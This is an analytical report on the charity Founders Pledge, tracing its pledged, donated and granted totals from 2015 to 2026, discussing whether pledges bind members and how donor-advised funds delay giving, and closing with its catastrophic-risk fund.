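# Founders Pledge: how much has been pledged, donated and granted since 2015

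## What members promise and what each total counts

Founders Pledge is a nonprofit whose members promise to give charity a share of the money they make from their companies. Most members founded technology companies or invest in them. Founders Pledge grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, and dates its launch to June 2015. It works through registered nonprofits in the UK, the US and Germany and charges members nothing. Donors, foundations and corporate partners pay for its operations, and members covered over 30% of the operating costs in 2024, according to its page *Our story*. That page put membership at over 2,050 in April 2025, and Founders Pledge now counts more than 2,300 members in over 45 countries, including Taavet Hinrikus of the money-transfer company Wise.

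After founders sign up, staff researchers recommend charities, advisers help members choose among them, and another team runs giving accounts and sends out the grants. Founders Pledge therefore counts money at several points between a founder's promise and a charity receiving the money, and publishes a different total for each.

### The terms

Members usually pledge a percentage of their personal proceeds from a future liquidity event, meaning a sale, a stock market listing or another event that turns their shares into money. Founders Pledge's *FAQ* lists a minimum of 5% and an average of over 10%. Under the older terms, the minimum was 2% and the average was about 7%. Some founders pledge 100%. David Silver, a former head of reinforcement learning at DeepMind, launched the AI company Ineffable Intelligence in April 2026 with $1.1 billion of seed funding. He committed all his personal gains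 from it through Founders Pledge, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026).

A member can also make a "progressive pledge", in which the percentage rises at thresholds the member sets. In an invented example, a member who promises 10% of the first $10 million and 50% of anything above it would owe $1 million on proceeds of $10 million and $11 million on proceeds of $30 million. Tripling the proceeds multiplies the gift by eleven, so the value of such a pledge depends heavily on how well the company does. Members who already have money can promise a fixed sum instead of a percentage.

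The promise covers the member's own money, not the company's, so it needs no approval from a board or investors, which was part of its early appeal. In *YC and Founders Pledge* (2016), Sam Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, recommended it to founders, saying it took about five minutes and did not affect other stockholders. Founders could sign first and choose who gets the money later.

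Members can still give the money to any nonprofit in the world, including one they have set up, and they are not obliged to follow the researchers' recommendations.

The pledge becomes void if the company fails or the member never makes money from the shares. Members whose companies succeed may still have to wait for some of their money. David Goldberg, the co-founder who runs Founders Pledge, distinguished three kinds of exit in *A conversation with David Goldberg, September 22, 2017* (2017), notes published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had funded the organisation. In a full exit, the founder receives cash or freely tradable shares and can give immediately. In a partial exit, the founder sells some of the holding and keeps the rest. In a structured exit, a buyer takes the whole company, but the founder must wait years for part of the proceeds.

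### Whether the pledge is legally binding

Older descriptions said without qualification that the pledge was legally binding. In a recruiting profile written when members had promised a little over $3 billion, Founders Pledge told applicants that every member makes "a legally binding pledge". EA Funds, a donation platform from the effective altruism movement, used the same phrase. Some press reports in 2026 still describe a binding contract.

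Founders Pledge now uses softer language. Its FAQ includes the phrases "a personal commitment" and "an accountability partner" but not "legally binding". The organisation advises anyone concerned about the legal implications to ask a lawyer. In *Our members*, it calls signing "a private commitment", and its invitation to join presents the pledge as a way of "holding your future self accountable".

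A change of tone on the website does not prove that the contract changed, because an organisation recruiting busy founders has an obvious reason to keep legal language off the pages they read. The agreement that members sign would settle this, but neither the FAQ nor the invitation to join reproduces it. In English law, for example, a promise to make a gift generally binds the donor only if it is made by deed.

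The charity's accounts offer only weak further evidence of whether members are obliged to give. Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) describes fulfilment as the point at which members have money and "choose to put their pledged assets" into one of the organisation's accounts. This could mean that giving is optional, or equally that members choose this account over another charitable vehicle, which the terms plainly allow. New members pledged £430 million in 2024, but the group's entire income that year was £246 million, so the trustees do not count a pledge as income when a member signs it. However, a conditional promise of an unknown sum, payable to any charity the member likes, would probably be left out of income even if a court would enforce it.

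Founders Pledge once presented the promise as legally binding but no longer does so in its main public terms. Members who signed earlier may therefore be bound even if newer ones are not. Enforcement looks unlikely in either case, because a pledge can be paid to any nonprofit, so no specific charity could sue for the money. Founders Pledge would presumably have to enforce it, but it relies on the goodwill of the same people for part of its budget.

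### What counts as keeping it

Members can fulfil their pledge by giving directly to a charity or by paying into a private foundation or a donor-advised fund (DAF), a charitable account from which the donor recommends grants later. A payment into a foundation or DAF counts on the day it is made, so a founder who pays the full 10% into her own foundation has kept the pledge even if the foundation has not yet made any grants.

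Founders Pledge treats a charitable LLC, an ordinary company that some wealthy donors use for their giving, more strictly than a foundation or DAF. Money in the LLC counts only when it reaches a charity. Founders Pledge gives no reason in its FAQ, but the difference makes sense because the owner of an LLC can generally take the money back, unlike a donor to a foundation or DAF.

Impact investments, which aim at a social benefit as well as a return, count if the member makes them with charitable money and the returns go back to charity. Here too, the money counts when it first enters the charitable vehicle. Investments for personal profit do not count. Gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations, American advocacy nonprofits that can lobby more freely than ordinary charities, count, but gifts to candidates, parties and political action committees never do.

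Much of the giving passes through DAFs, and Founders Pledge offers its own in all three of its countries. Founders Pledge's *Give more, better* describes the American version, in which the account belongs to Founders Pledge Inc., a US public charity. A member opens it with at least $10,000 in cash, listed securities or cryptocurrency, or in private shares if she chooses the "premium" account. She gets her tax deduction immediately, because the contribution already counts as a gift to charity for tax purposes. Founders Pledge sells any marketable securities when it receives them. A premium holder can then have the balance invested in one of four pools, where it grows tax-free, for an annual fee that starts at 0.45%.

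When a member wants to make a grant, she proposes a recipient. Staff check the organisation, and the trustees or people acting for them approve the payment. Her role is legally advisory, though the charity normally follows her wishes. Most grants within the US must be at least $1,000, and most grants abroad at least $10,000. Founders Pledge waives the $35 processing fee for charities it recommends.

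Members can also put money into the charitable sector before the liquidity event that their pledge depends on. American DAF holders have been able to do this by giving private shares since 2024. In an example published by Founders Pledge, a Californian founder expects $50 million from the sale of her company and promises 10% of it. If she gives $5 million of shares before the sale, the gift costs her roughly a quarter of what the same gift in cash would, because of the tax she avoids.

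No law sets a deadline for granting the money in a donor-advised fund (DAF), whereas an American private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its assets each year. Allardice and Goldberg (2026) point out this difference in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*. Nick Allardice runs GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, and Goldberg's organisation sells the kind of account they are criticising. They argue that DAFs create little incentive to grant soon, because the donor has already had the tax deduction and the provider usually earns fees on whatever stays in the account, so "later can mean 12 months, 12 years, or never". They want providers to build their accounts around making grants. The waived fees at Founders Pledge are a modest step in that direction, but it also offers an investment pool for members who plan to start granting in five years or more.

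### The four totals

The pledged total is Founders Pledge's estimate of the value of all the promises, based on company valuations, members' shareholdings and the percentages promised. The donated total, which the organisation also calls money "moved to the charitable sector", is what people have given, including money still in a DAF. The granted total is what has gone on to charities and charitable funds. The high-impact total is the part of those grants that went to charities and funds that the researchers recommend.

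All four totals are available for April 2025. Founders Pledge's *Our story* lists more than $11.5 billion pledged and over $1.5 billion donated. *Our impact* repeats the $1.5 billion and adds $988 million granted and $355 million to high-impact recommendations.

In a hypothetical example, a founder pledges 10% of her sale proceeds when her shares are worth $1 million on paper, and she later sells them for that amount. She pays the $100,000 she owes into a DAF. In the same year she grants $30,000 from it, $20,000 to a local hospice and $10,000 to a charity on the recommended list.

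| Step | Pledged | Donated | Granted | High-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She signs the pledge | +$100,000 | – | – | – |
| She sells her shares for $1 million | – | – | – | – |
| She pays $100,000 into a DAF | – | +$100,000 | – | – |
| She grants $20,000 to the hospice | – | – | +$20,000 | – |
| She grants $10,000 to a recommended charity | – | – | +$10,000 | +$10,000 |

At the end of the year she has kept her pledge in full, and $70,000 is still in the account. The last $10,000 appears in all four totals, so adding them would count it four times. If her company had failed, only the step in the first row would have happened.

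Much of the money donated did not begin as a founder's pledge, so dividing the donated total by the pledged total does not give the share of promises that members have kept. The trustees report more than $143 million in grants to high-impact recommendations in 2024, a figure that includes gifts from the wider public. Over $85 million of it, or about 59%, came through "Philanthropy Partnerships", an advisory programme for very wealthy donors. A single non-member gave $40 million that year, most of it for the organisation's Climate Fund.

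The definition of granted money also includes grants to "funds". Founders Pledge runs and recommends its own pooled funds for climate change, global catastrophic risks and other causes. If our founder had sent her $10,000 to one of them, the granted and high-impact totals would apparently have risen immediately, even if the fund's managers had not yet chosen a charity. Founders Pledge's *2022 FP Impact Report* described the category as grants to "end-user charities and funds", but by April 2025 the label was just "charities and funds". "End-user" suggests that transfers from one DAF to another do not count, which is a sensible rule, but the shorter label no longer makes it explicit.

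The $143 million "high-impact" total counts all the money that recommended charities and funds received, including gifts from donors who would have supported them anyway. The trustees write that their main aim is narrower: to move additional money to recommended charities, meaning money that would not have reached them otherwise. The total excludes grants to charities the researchers have never examined, even excellent ones. At the end of 2024 the list had 96 live recommendations, which the trustees thought could make good use of about $2.5 billion.

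The terms have also changed. In the 2017 conversation with Open Philanthropy, "money moved" meant donations that had reached the final charities. Today "moved to the charitable sector" includes every deposit in a DAF, so an early figure for money moved is best compared with later figures for grants.

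## The pledged total, from $1 billion in 2017 to the rise of 2026

Members had pledged $1 billion by November 2017 and $13.6 billion by October 2026. Founders Pledge overwrites the old total when it updates a page, so tracing the total over time requires collecting dated versions of its pages.

Founders Pledge's tenth-anniversary report gives the early milestones in *Impact summary* and the exact counts for 1 March 2025 in *A committed community*. The latest total appears on Founders Pledge's home page and in its *Support our mission*. The home page figures date from an October update, and the year is almost certainly 2026 because the donated total beside them is higher than one published after the end of 2025.

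| Date | Pledged total | Members | Average per member (calculated) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | about $28 million | – | – | Unconfirmed; attributed to an interview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours |
| November 2017 | $1 billion | – | – | Founders Pledge, *Impact summary* |
| September 2018 | – | 1,000 | – | Founders Pledge, *Impact summary* |
| Undated, before 2022 | over $3 billion | over 1,500 | $2.0 million | Founders Pledge, recruiting profile |
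| 2022 | over $8 billion | over 1,700 | $4.7 million | EA Funds |
| May 2023 | $9.3 billion | – | – | Unconfirmed |
| October 2024 | $10.3 billion | – | – | Unconfirmed |
| January 2025 | over $10 billion | over 2,000 | $5.0 million | Founders Pledge, *Our story* |
| 1 March 2025 | $10.9 billion | 2,045 | $5.3 million | Founders Pledge, *A committed community* |
| April 2025 | over $11.5 billion | over 2,050 | $5.6 million | Founders Pledge, *Our story* |
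| October 2026 | $13.6 billion | over 2,300 | $5.9 million | Founders Pledge, home page |

The unconfirmed totals for 2023 and 2024 at least fit the figures on either side of them.

The fewest figures are available for 2018 to 2021. The recruiting profile is undated, but its member count suggests it was written between September 2018 and 2022. Between that profile and the 2022 figures, membership grew by about 200 and the pledged total by about $5 billion. The increase equals about $25 million per new member, compared with an average of $2 million per existing member.

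New members probably don't account for the whole jump from $3 billion to $8 billion. By March 2025 the 2,045 members had made over 2,500 pledges, so some members have pledged more than once, perhaps when they started another company. Startup valuations also rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and Founders Pledge may have raised the recorded value of older pledges to match. Or one or two founders may have pledged enormous sums. The published totals don't show how much each of these contributed, so the jump is poor evidence that founders in general became more generous.

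The membership series is steadier. Founders Pledge had over 2,000 members in January 2025 and gained 241 that year, so it should have ended the year with at least 2,241. Founders Pledge's *Our Community*, which covers 2025, gives the count as "2,200+", so hardly any members seem to leave. The home page labels its figure "Members who've pledged", which would fit a count of everyone who has ever signed, including founders whose companies have since closed.

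### New pledges by year

| Year | New pledges | New members | Average per new member (calculated) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.3 billion | 80 | $16.3 million | Unconfirmed |
| 2023 | $400 million | – | – | Unconfirmed |
| 2024 | $551 million | 139 | $4.0 million | Sum matches the trustees' report; member count unconfirmed |
| 2025 | $1.5 billion | 241 | $6.2 million | Founders Pledge, *Support our mission* |
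| 2026, to August | $4 billion | – | – | Second-hand, from summaries of a Wired article |

The 2024 sum is the £430 million in the trustees' report, converted at about $1.28 to the pound.

The number of new members in a year is a poor guide to the amount pledged. If the 2022 figures are right, 80 new members pledged more than twice as much that year as 139 did in 2024. The average pledges are also too large for an ordinary startup founder. A founder who owns a fifth of her company and pledges 10% of her proceeds is promising 2% of the company's value. On those terms, the 2024 average implies a company worth about $200 million, and the 2022 average implies one worth about $800 million. Most founders who sign early run companies worth less than that, so a small number of much larger pledges must be raising the averages.

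Founders Pledge does not publish the sizes of individual pledges, but a single large one could greatly raise the average. If one founder had promised $1 billion of the $1.5 billion pledged in 2025, the other 240 new members would have averaged about $2.1 million, a third of the average calculated from the published figures. The averages may also be too high because Founders Pledge lists 241 new members and $1.5 billion in pledges without saying that all the money came from the new members.

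### How a promise becomes a dollar figure

Founders Pledge's estimate of each pledge depends on the company's valuation. The $28 million figure from 2015 was reportedly based on valuations from each company's latest funding round.

In a hypothetical example, a founder owns 20% of a company that investors value at $100 million, and she pledges 10% of her proceeds. Her stake is worth $20 million on paper, so her pledge adds $2 million to the total. The amount she eventually owes will depend on how the company does.

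| What happens to the company | She receives | She owes charity | Difference from the $2 million recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sells for $1 billion | $200 million | $20 million | +$18 million |
| It sells for $100 million | $20 million | $2 million | none |
| It sells for $30 million | $6 million | $600,000 | −$1.4 million |
| It fails | nothing | nothing | −$2 million |

The table's figures for the founder are optimistic because they assume that she still owns 20% at the end. If new investors get a quarter of the company in a later funding round, her 20% shrinks to 15%. Startup investors also tend to hold preferred shares, which often entitle them to get their money back before anyone else is paid. If they had put in $25 million on those terms, a $30 million sale would leave only $5 million for all the other shareholders. The price set in a funding round is for these better-protected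 shares, so it tends to overstate what the founder's own shares would fetch.

This does not mean that the pledged total as a whole is too high. Suppose 100 founders each make the same $2 million pledge, for a recorded total of $200 million. Sixty of the companies fail, thirty sell for $30 million each and ten sell for $1 billion each. Together the founders owe $218 million, slightly more than the recorded total, even though 90 of the 100 pledges fell short. If the top ten companies sell for $300 million each instead, the founders owe only $78 million. The accuracy of the total depends almost entirely on how much the few most successful companies sell for, which nobody knows when the founders sign.

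The meaning of the total also depends on whether Founders Pledge updates the $2 million after recording it. If it never changes the entry, the total reflects the estimated value of pledges on the day people made them. If it revises the entry after each funding round, the total is an estimate of what charities might receive. It could also wait until the company sells or closes and then correct the figure. *Our story*, *A committed community* and *Support our mission* all give the total without specifying which method Founders Pledge uses or whether it removes pledges that have become void.

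The pledged total has never fallen from one dated figure to the next, although startup valuations dropped sharply in 2022 and 2023 and some members' companies must have failed. Between May 2023 and October 2024 it rose by about $1 billion. New pledges in 2023 and 2024 came to about $950 million, and some of those fell outside that period. If the unconfirmed figures are right, new pledges alone barely account for the rise, so any large write-downs must have been offset by markups elsewhere. The simplest explanation is that most old pledges stay in the total at roughly their original value.

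The size of the pledged total matters to Founders Pledge because it tells the donors who fund its running costs that pledges are a return on their money. *Support our mission* includes a calculator that converts a gift towards running costs into amounts pledged, donated and sent to recommended charities. Founders Pledge reports that every dollar invested in its mission in 2025 led to $31.10 in donations, which implies a budget of about $11.5 million. New pledges that year came to about $130 per dollar of that budget, but this figure depends on the valuations of companies that mostly have not been sold.

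### The rise of 2026

In April 2026, David Silver pledged everything he makes from the AI company Ineffable Intelligence. It is the largest pledge in the history of Founders Pledge. Investors had just bought into the company at a valuation of $5.1 billion, and Tech.eu reported that the pledge was likely to be worth "multiple billions".

That estimate is plausible, but Silver would have to own about 39% of the company for his shares to be worth even $2 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation. If the valuation includes the $1.1 billion of seed money, as such figures often do, the new investors own about 22% and everyone else's shares are worth roughly $4 billion, which is the most Silver's pledge could be worth at the April price. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported in September that the company had hired six senior people under that title, and any new shares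 issued to them would dilute Silver's stake. Kahn still put the company's value at $5 billion, so there had been no markup since the spring.

If Silver owned half the company, his pledge would be worth about $2.6 billion on paper, nearly a fifth of the latest published total. A 25% fall in Ineffable's value would then reduce the pledge by about $640 million, more than all the new pledges of 2024. Because he has promised 100%, any gain or loss on his shares would change the amount for charity equally.

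Second-hand summaries of Wired's *These AI Barons Are Ready to Give Away Their Fortunes*, from August 2026, put new pledges for the year so far at $4 billion. That would be more than in any previous year in the table, and Silver's pledge could account for well over half of it.

But the $4 billion is inconsistent with the total on the home page. Adding it to the April 2025 total of $11.5 billion gives $15.5 billion, even without pledges from the rest of 2025. The October 2026 total is $13.6 billion, at least $1.9 billion lower.

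Part of the explanation may be that Founders Pledge updates the pledged total less often than the donated one, since the same $13.6 billion appears beside donated totals of both $1.9 billion and $2 billion. But the pledged total cannot be left over from 2025. Adding all of that year's pledges to the March 2025 figure gives only $12.4 billion, so another $1.2 billion must have come from 2026 pledges or from higher valuations of old ones.

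The $13.6 billion total probably does not include Silver's pledge at close to its reported value. If Founders Pledge had entered it at $2 billion, everyone else who signed in the year and a half after April 2025 would account for only about $100 million of the growth. That is far below the normal pace, unless Founders Pledge also removed a large amount of old pledges. More likely, it has not yet added Silver's pledge or has entered it at a cautious value. Until Founders Pledge updates or explains the total, $13.6 billion is the figure to cite, with the warning that it may leave out the largest pledge anyone has made.

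According to the summaries of the Wired article, people in the AI industry also made about a third of all pledges by value. That is about $4.5 billion of the $13.6 billion total, and it would be more than $5 billion if the total fully included the 2026 pledges. Silver alone could account for around half of either amount. The industry's share also depends on which companies count as AI companies. Founders Pledge lists its members' companies, which include DeepMind, the driverless-vehicle company Nuro and UiPath, which sells software that automates office work. Any count would include DeepMind, but someone could reasonably leave out UiPath.

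More such pledges may follow, since Allardice and Goldberg expect many of the people building AI to become very rich soon. But they are wary of relying on such large pledges alone. They find that "follow-through looks underwhelming" on the Giving Pledge, a public commitment some of the world's wealthiest people made in 2010 to give away most of their fortunes. They blame much of this on what happens once the money arrives, when newly rich founders get conflicting advice from lawyers, financial advisers and colleagues, and some go back to work and miss the chance to give.

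## Money donated and granted, and the gap to the pledges

By autumn 2026, Founders Pledge's members and other donors had given about $1.9 billion to charity, compared with $13.6 billion pledged. Donations are easier to count than pledges because their value does not depend on what a private company might sell for, but some of the published figures still conflict.

The donated total for 2022 comes from Founders Pledge's *2022 Impact Report*, and the total for March 2025 comes from its *10 Year Impact Report* (2025). The early figures for high-impact recommendations come from the annual accounts.

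| Date | Donated | Granted | High-impact | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | – | – | over $13.5 million | Founders Pledge, 2020 accounts |
| End of 2021 | – | – | $40 million | Founders Pledge, 2021 accounts |
| End of 2022 | $839 million | $284 million | $66 million | Founders Pledge, *2022 Impact Report* |
| May 2023 | $891 million | – | – | Unconfirmed |
| End of 2024 | – | – | $298 million | Founders Pledge, 2024 accounts |
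| 1 March 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | $323 million | Founders Pledge, *10 Year Impact Report* |
| April 2025 | $1.5 billion | $988 million | $355 million | Founders Pledge, *Our impact* |
| March 2026 | over $1.7 billion | – | $493 million | Founders Pledge, impact report for 2025 |
| Autumn 2026 | $1.9 billion | – | – | Founders Pledge, *Support our mission* |

On these figures, the donated total passed $1 billion around the end of 2023. The $839 million had to grow by $161 million, and Founders Pledge reported $168 million of donations that year. Two of its other pages imply slightly different amounts. *High-impact giving* puts the $84 million that went to recommended charities at 53% of all donations, which implies a total of about $158 million. *Operating model* lists $22 donated for each dollar of Founders Pledge's $8.2 million costs, or about $180 million. If giving was steady, the donated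 total reached $1 billion between late November 2023 and early January 2024.

The yearly figures are as follows.

| Year | Donated | Granted | High-impact | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $117 million | $62 million | $24 million | Founders Pledge, 2021 accounts |
| 2022 | – | $67 million | $26 million | Founders Pledge, *2022 Impact Report* |
| 2023 | $168 million | – | $84 million | Founders Pledge, impact report for 2023 |
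| 2024 | $238 million | $222 million | $143 million | Founders Pledge, 2024 accounts; Founders Pledge, *Our impact* |
| 2025 | $359 million | $297–298 million | $193–196 million | Founders Pledge, *Support our mission*; Founders Pledge, impact report for 2025 |

High-impact recommendations received about 39% of the money granted in 2021 and 2022, and about 65% in 2024 and 2025.

### Whether the figures agree

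The high-impact figures are the most consistent. Adding the yearly amounts for 2023 and 2024 to the 2022 all-time total of $66 million gives $293 million, close to the published $298 million. Adding the 2025 amount to the published figure gives $491 million, almost exactly the total in the March 2026 report. However, Founders Pledge gave a lower all-time total of $52.1 million in its 2022 accounts, possibly because the accounts refer only to charities, while the impact report includes funds.

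The totals for money donated match the yearly figures less well. The yearly figures add up to $1.245 billion by the end of 2024. To reach $1.5 billion by April 2025, donors would have had to give $255 million in four months, out of $359 million for the whole year. Founders Pledge more likely added older donations to the running total without revising the yearly figures. The yearly figures also add up to $1.604 billion by the end of 2025, about $100 million less than the total published in March 2026. If the missing $100 million dates from before 2023, the total actually passed $1 billion around the middle of 2023.

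In the audited accounts for 2024, the trustees report that the community moved $238 million (£186 million) to the charitable sector that year, through Founders Pledge's own accounts and other channels. But the same accounts show that the group's restricted donations, which exclude gifts towards its running costs, came to £236 million, or about $302 million. The first figure should be at least as large as the second, because it also includes gifts made elsewhere. Some of the £236 million may have come from donors' own foundations and so already have been in the charitable sector. The running total may include that money anyway, since using $302 million for 2024 would bring the sum for the end of 2025 to $1.668 billion.

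There is a larger discrepancy in Founders Pledge's *5 Moments of Progress We're Proud Of* (2025), a post looking back on the year. It puts members' donations at "over $2 billion", but the later impact report puts them at just over $1.7 billion. A running total of irrevocable gifts cannot fall, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or must count something different. The yearly figures support the lower total, and the post gives no breakdown of the higher one. The home page also showed $2 billion in October 2026, which is plausible for that date because donors giving at the 2025 pace would have added about $300 million in the first ten months of 2026.

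The grant figures are the hardest to reconcile. No headline figure is available for 2023, but the group's accounts include £101 million (about $126 million) of grants that year.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Published total, end of 2022 | $284 million |
| Grants in 2023, from the accounts | about $126 million |
| Grants in 2024 | $222 million |
| January to April 2025, taken as a third of the year's grants | about $99 million |
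| Sum | about $731 million |
| Published total, April 2025 | $988 million |
| Unexplained | about $257 million |

Timing cannot explain the difference. Even if donors had made all of 2025's grants by April, the sum would be only about $930 million. If the missing grants were all made in 2023, that year's grants would have totaled $383 million, more than twice what donors gave.

A change of definition could explain it, but neither the accounts for 2022 and 2024 nor Founders Pledge's summaries of giving in 2023 mention one. The US tax figures do not explain it either, because they are far too small and the group accounts already include them. Intellispect's *Founders Pledge Inc* lists $36.8 million of expenses for the US arm in 2023, and Grantable's *Founders Pledge Inc* lists $26.3 million of giving in 2024.

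The most likely explanation is that Founders Pledge learned about older gifts that members had made without its help. *Founders Pledge Ltd*, the Charity Commission's register entry for England and Wales, lists the group's grants from 2019 to 2023. Together with those in the 2024 accounts, they total about $424 million at each year's average exchange rate. Even allowing for grants in early 2025, nearly half of the $988 million must have reached charities by other routes, such as members' own foundations. Founders Pledge depends on members to report such gifts, so late reports could raise the total by hundreds of millions of dollars. The high-impact total did not jump in the same way, which suggests that almost all of the extra money went to charities outside the recommended list, as would be likely if members were giving on their own.

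This also means that auditors can check only part of the donated total. The group's income from 2019 to 2022 was about $166 million, a fifth of the $839 million Founders Pledge had counted by the end of 2022. Its income before 2019 was probably small. Most of the early giving therefore went elsewhere, and the figure for it comes from what members told Founders Pledge.

### From pledges to grants in April 2025

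April 2025 is the latest date with published figures for all four totals. By then, donors had given about $13 for every $100 pledged. About $8.60 had gone on to charities and funds, including $3.10 to high-impact recommendations.

About $512 million had therefore entered the charitable sector without being recorded as a grant. Founders Pledge held about $140 million (£112 million) of this in restricted funds at the end of 2024. The other $370 million or so was presumably in members' foundations and in DAFs at other providers. Charities may already have received some of it if members had not reported their latest grants.

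### Why 13% is not a fulfilment rate

Many pledges are not yet due, some never will be, and some of the donated money did not come from pledges, so the 13% is not the share of promises members have kept. In 2025, for example, an anonymous donor gave $50 million to Founders Pledge's Climate Fund, the largest single gift in the organization's history, and nobody outside the organization can tell whether it fulfilled a pledge.

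New pledges also lower the percentage immediately, while the donations they lead to may take years to arrive. The trustees put the pledged total at about $3.5 billion at the end of 2020 and $9.5 billion at the end of 2022. Donors had probably given between $600 million and $660 million by the end of 2020 (working back from the $839 million), which was 17% to 19% of the pledges at that time. They gave roughly another $200 million over the next two years, but the ratio fell to under 9% because the pledged total almost tripled.

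David Silver's pledge could have the same effect. The ratio was about 14% in autumn 2026, and adding his pledge at $2 billion would cut it to 12% as soon as Founders Pledge recorded it, before he owed anything.

Comparing donations with older pledges gives a very different result. The $1.5 billion donated by April 2025 equals 43% of the pledges that existed at the end of 2020, more than four years earlier. This is not a fulfilment rate either, because some of the donations came from later pledges or from no pledge at all.

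A real fulfilment rate would leave out everyone whose pledge is not yet due:

**Fulfilment rate = money given by members who have received their proceeds ÷ money those members owe**

Suppose ten founders each make a pledge worth $1 million. Four sell their companies and so owe $1 million each. Three pay in full and the fourth pays nothing. The fulfilment rate is 75%, but donations are 30% of pledges. If five more founders sign pledges of the same size, donations fall to 20% of pledges while the fulfilment rate stays at 75%.

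### Evidence on whether members pay

Founders Pledge does not appear to publish a fulfilment rate. The trustees' report for 2024 contains no such rate and no account of the organisation enforcing a pledge.

Readers cannot infer unpaid pledges from the accounts either. The trustees record pledged money only when it arrives, because a member may send it to a private foundation or another charity instead. If they recorded pledges as money owed to the charity, the accounts would show write-offs for the ones that members failed to pay.

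A few weak clues suggest that Founders Pledge rarely or never enforces its pledges. The trustees' main risks for 2024 include losing large donors and an economic downturn that leaves members with less cash, but not members refusing to pay. The group also spent only about £135,000 on legal fees that year across three countries, which would not cover many lawsuits against rich founders. It is hard to infer from this how many members pay, since an organisation that relies on goodwill might never sue even if many did not.

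Growth in total giving is also poor evidence of how much the typical member gives. The trustees warn that a small number of donors provide most of the money for high-impact recommendations. A few donors could therefore raise the totals every year even if many members who had sold their companies gave nothing.

Outsiders know more about the Giving Pledge, whose signatories promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lifetimes or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank that campaigns against inequality, examined the signatories in a 2025 report, *The Giving Pledge at 15*, which Lutz (2025) summarised in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*. Among the living Americans who signed in 2010, only Laura and John Arnold had given away half their wealth. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, eight had met the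 pledge before death. Thirty-two of the original 57 American signatories were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166% after inflation.

The headline of Lutz's article reported these results as nine of 256 signatories, or under 4%. Treating that as a fulfilment rate repeats the mistake of reading Founders Pledge's 13% as one, because most of the 256 are alive and can still give through their wills. The figure of eight out of 22, or 36%, is a better measure because those donors had died, although gifts from their estates could raise it.

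The Giving Pledge replied that the report used incomplete data and left out important forms of giving, including gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. This is hard to reconcile with the think tank's estimate that the 2010 signatories had donated $206 billion, about 80% of it to private foundations. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether to count money in a foundation as given, which Founders Pledge does.

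The comparison with the Giving Pledge is weak evidence of how Founders Pledge members behave. Members usually promise a share of the proceeds from one company, which is a much smaller commitment than half of a fortune and is due at a sale rather than at death. Researchers can estimate follow-through on the Giving Pledge because its signatories are named billionaires whose wealth journalists track. Founders Pledge does not publish the size of individual pledges, so outsiders cannot make the same estimate for its members.

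### Money waiting in donor-advised funds

A member can keep her pledge in full by paying into a donor-advised fund (DAF), and the money can then stay there indefinitely. Allardice and Goldberg argued in August 2026 that this is a serious flaw in American philanthropy. They estimated that American DAFs hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year, though a substantial part of that only moves to another DAF. Fidelity Charitable, the DAF provider linked to the investment company Fidelity, took in nearly $16 billion in 2024, more than any other American charity. Allardice and Goldberg suggested that reforms start with accounts whose owners took the tax deduction years ago and have granted nothing since.

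Founders Pledge's accounts show how quickly it grants the money it receives. Its "pledge fulfilment fund" holds restricted money that it has received but not yet granted. The last column below divides each year's grants by the sum of those grants and the fund's year-end balance.

| Year | Grants | Left at year end | Share granted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £6.2 million | £14.5 million | 30% |
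| 2021 | £32.0 million | £17.8 million | 64% |
| 2022 | £41.3 million | £24.3 million | 63% |
| 2023 | £101.1 million | £27.7 million | 78% |
| 2024 | £148.9 million | £111.7 million | 57% |

By this measure, money has moved much faster through Founders Pledge since 2021 than through American DAFs as a whole. But the fund also includes money from very wealthy advisory clients and gifts to the pooled funds, some of which may pass through within months. A few large, quick grants could keep the overall figure high even if many accounts never make a grant.

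The balance quadrupled in 2024, and nearly all the growth was in the US. According to Grantable, the American arm's assets grew about 15-fold that year to $117.6 million, while its giving fell by a fifth. One year is too short to show that Founders Pledge is hoarding money, especially if much of it arrived late in the year. But the restricted funds' investments also rose from £2.5 million at the end of 2023 to £48 million at the end of 2024, so Founders Pledge expected to hold some of the money for a while.

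Founders Pledge also has some of the incentives that its co-founder criticises. Its agreement with the bank UBS offered continued preferential terms if the assets it placed there passed $100 million by the second quarter of 2025. In 2025 Founders Pledge introduced investment options in the US and UK so that members could "grow funds tax-free while thinking through their granting decisions". These options may encourage the delay that Allardice and Goldberg warn about, although they also keep inflation from reducing the value of money that members would have waited to grant anyway.

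Other incentives favour granting. The donors who cover Founders Pledge's running costs judge it partly by how much money reaches recommended charities. The trustees want to influence $350 million of giving to these charities in 2030. Staff have also tested prompts in the members' app to increase giving.

Some delay is deliberate. Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund invests donations until its managers see an unusually good opportunity, which could take decades or centuries. But a member's gift to the fund may count as granted straight away, because the granted total includes money sent to funds.

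It is also unclear which American rules apply. Founders Pledge tells prospective account holders that its US arm is a public charity, but the trustees call it a private foundation, and it filed a private foundation's tax return for 2024. The US arm's giving that year was equal to about 22% of its year-end assets, so it would probably have easily met the 5% minimum for private foundations. But the minimum applies to the whole organisation, so individual accounts could still remain untouched. The group's financial statements do not show how many have.

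## How much has gone to catastrophic risks and AI

Founders Pledge opened its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund in October 2022. Anyone can donate to it, and staff choose the grants. By the end of 2025 it had received $10,926,221 and granted $3,573,260, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*.

About three-quarters of the donations arrived in 2025. The fund received $8,252,884 that year, granted $1,676,315 to ten projects and had $7,463,410 available on 3 December. The balance was large partly because much of the money came late in the year and the managers planned to spend most of it in the following quarters.

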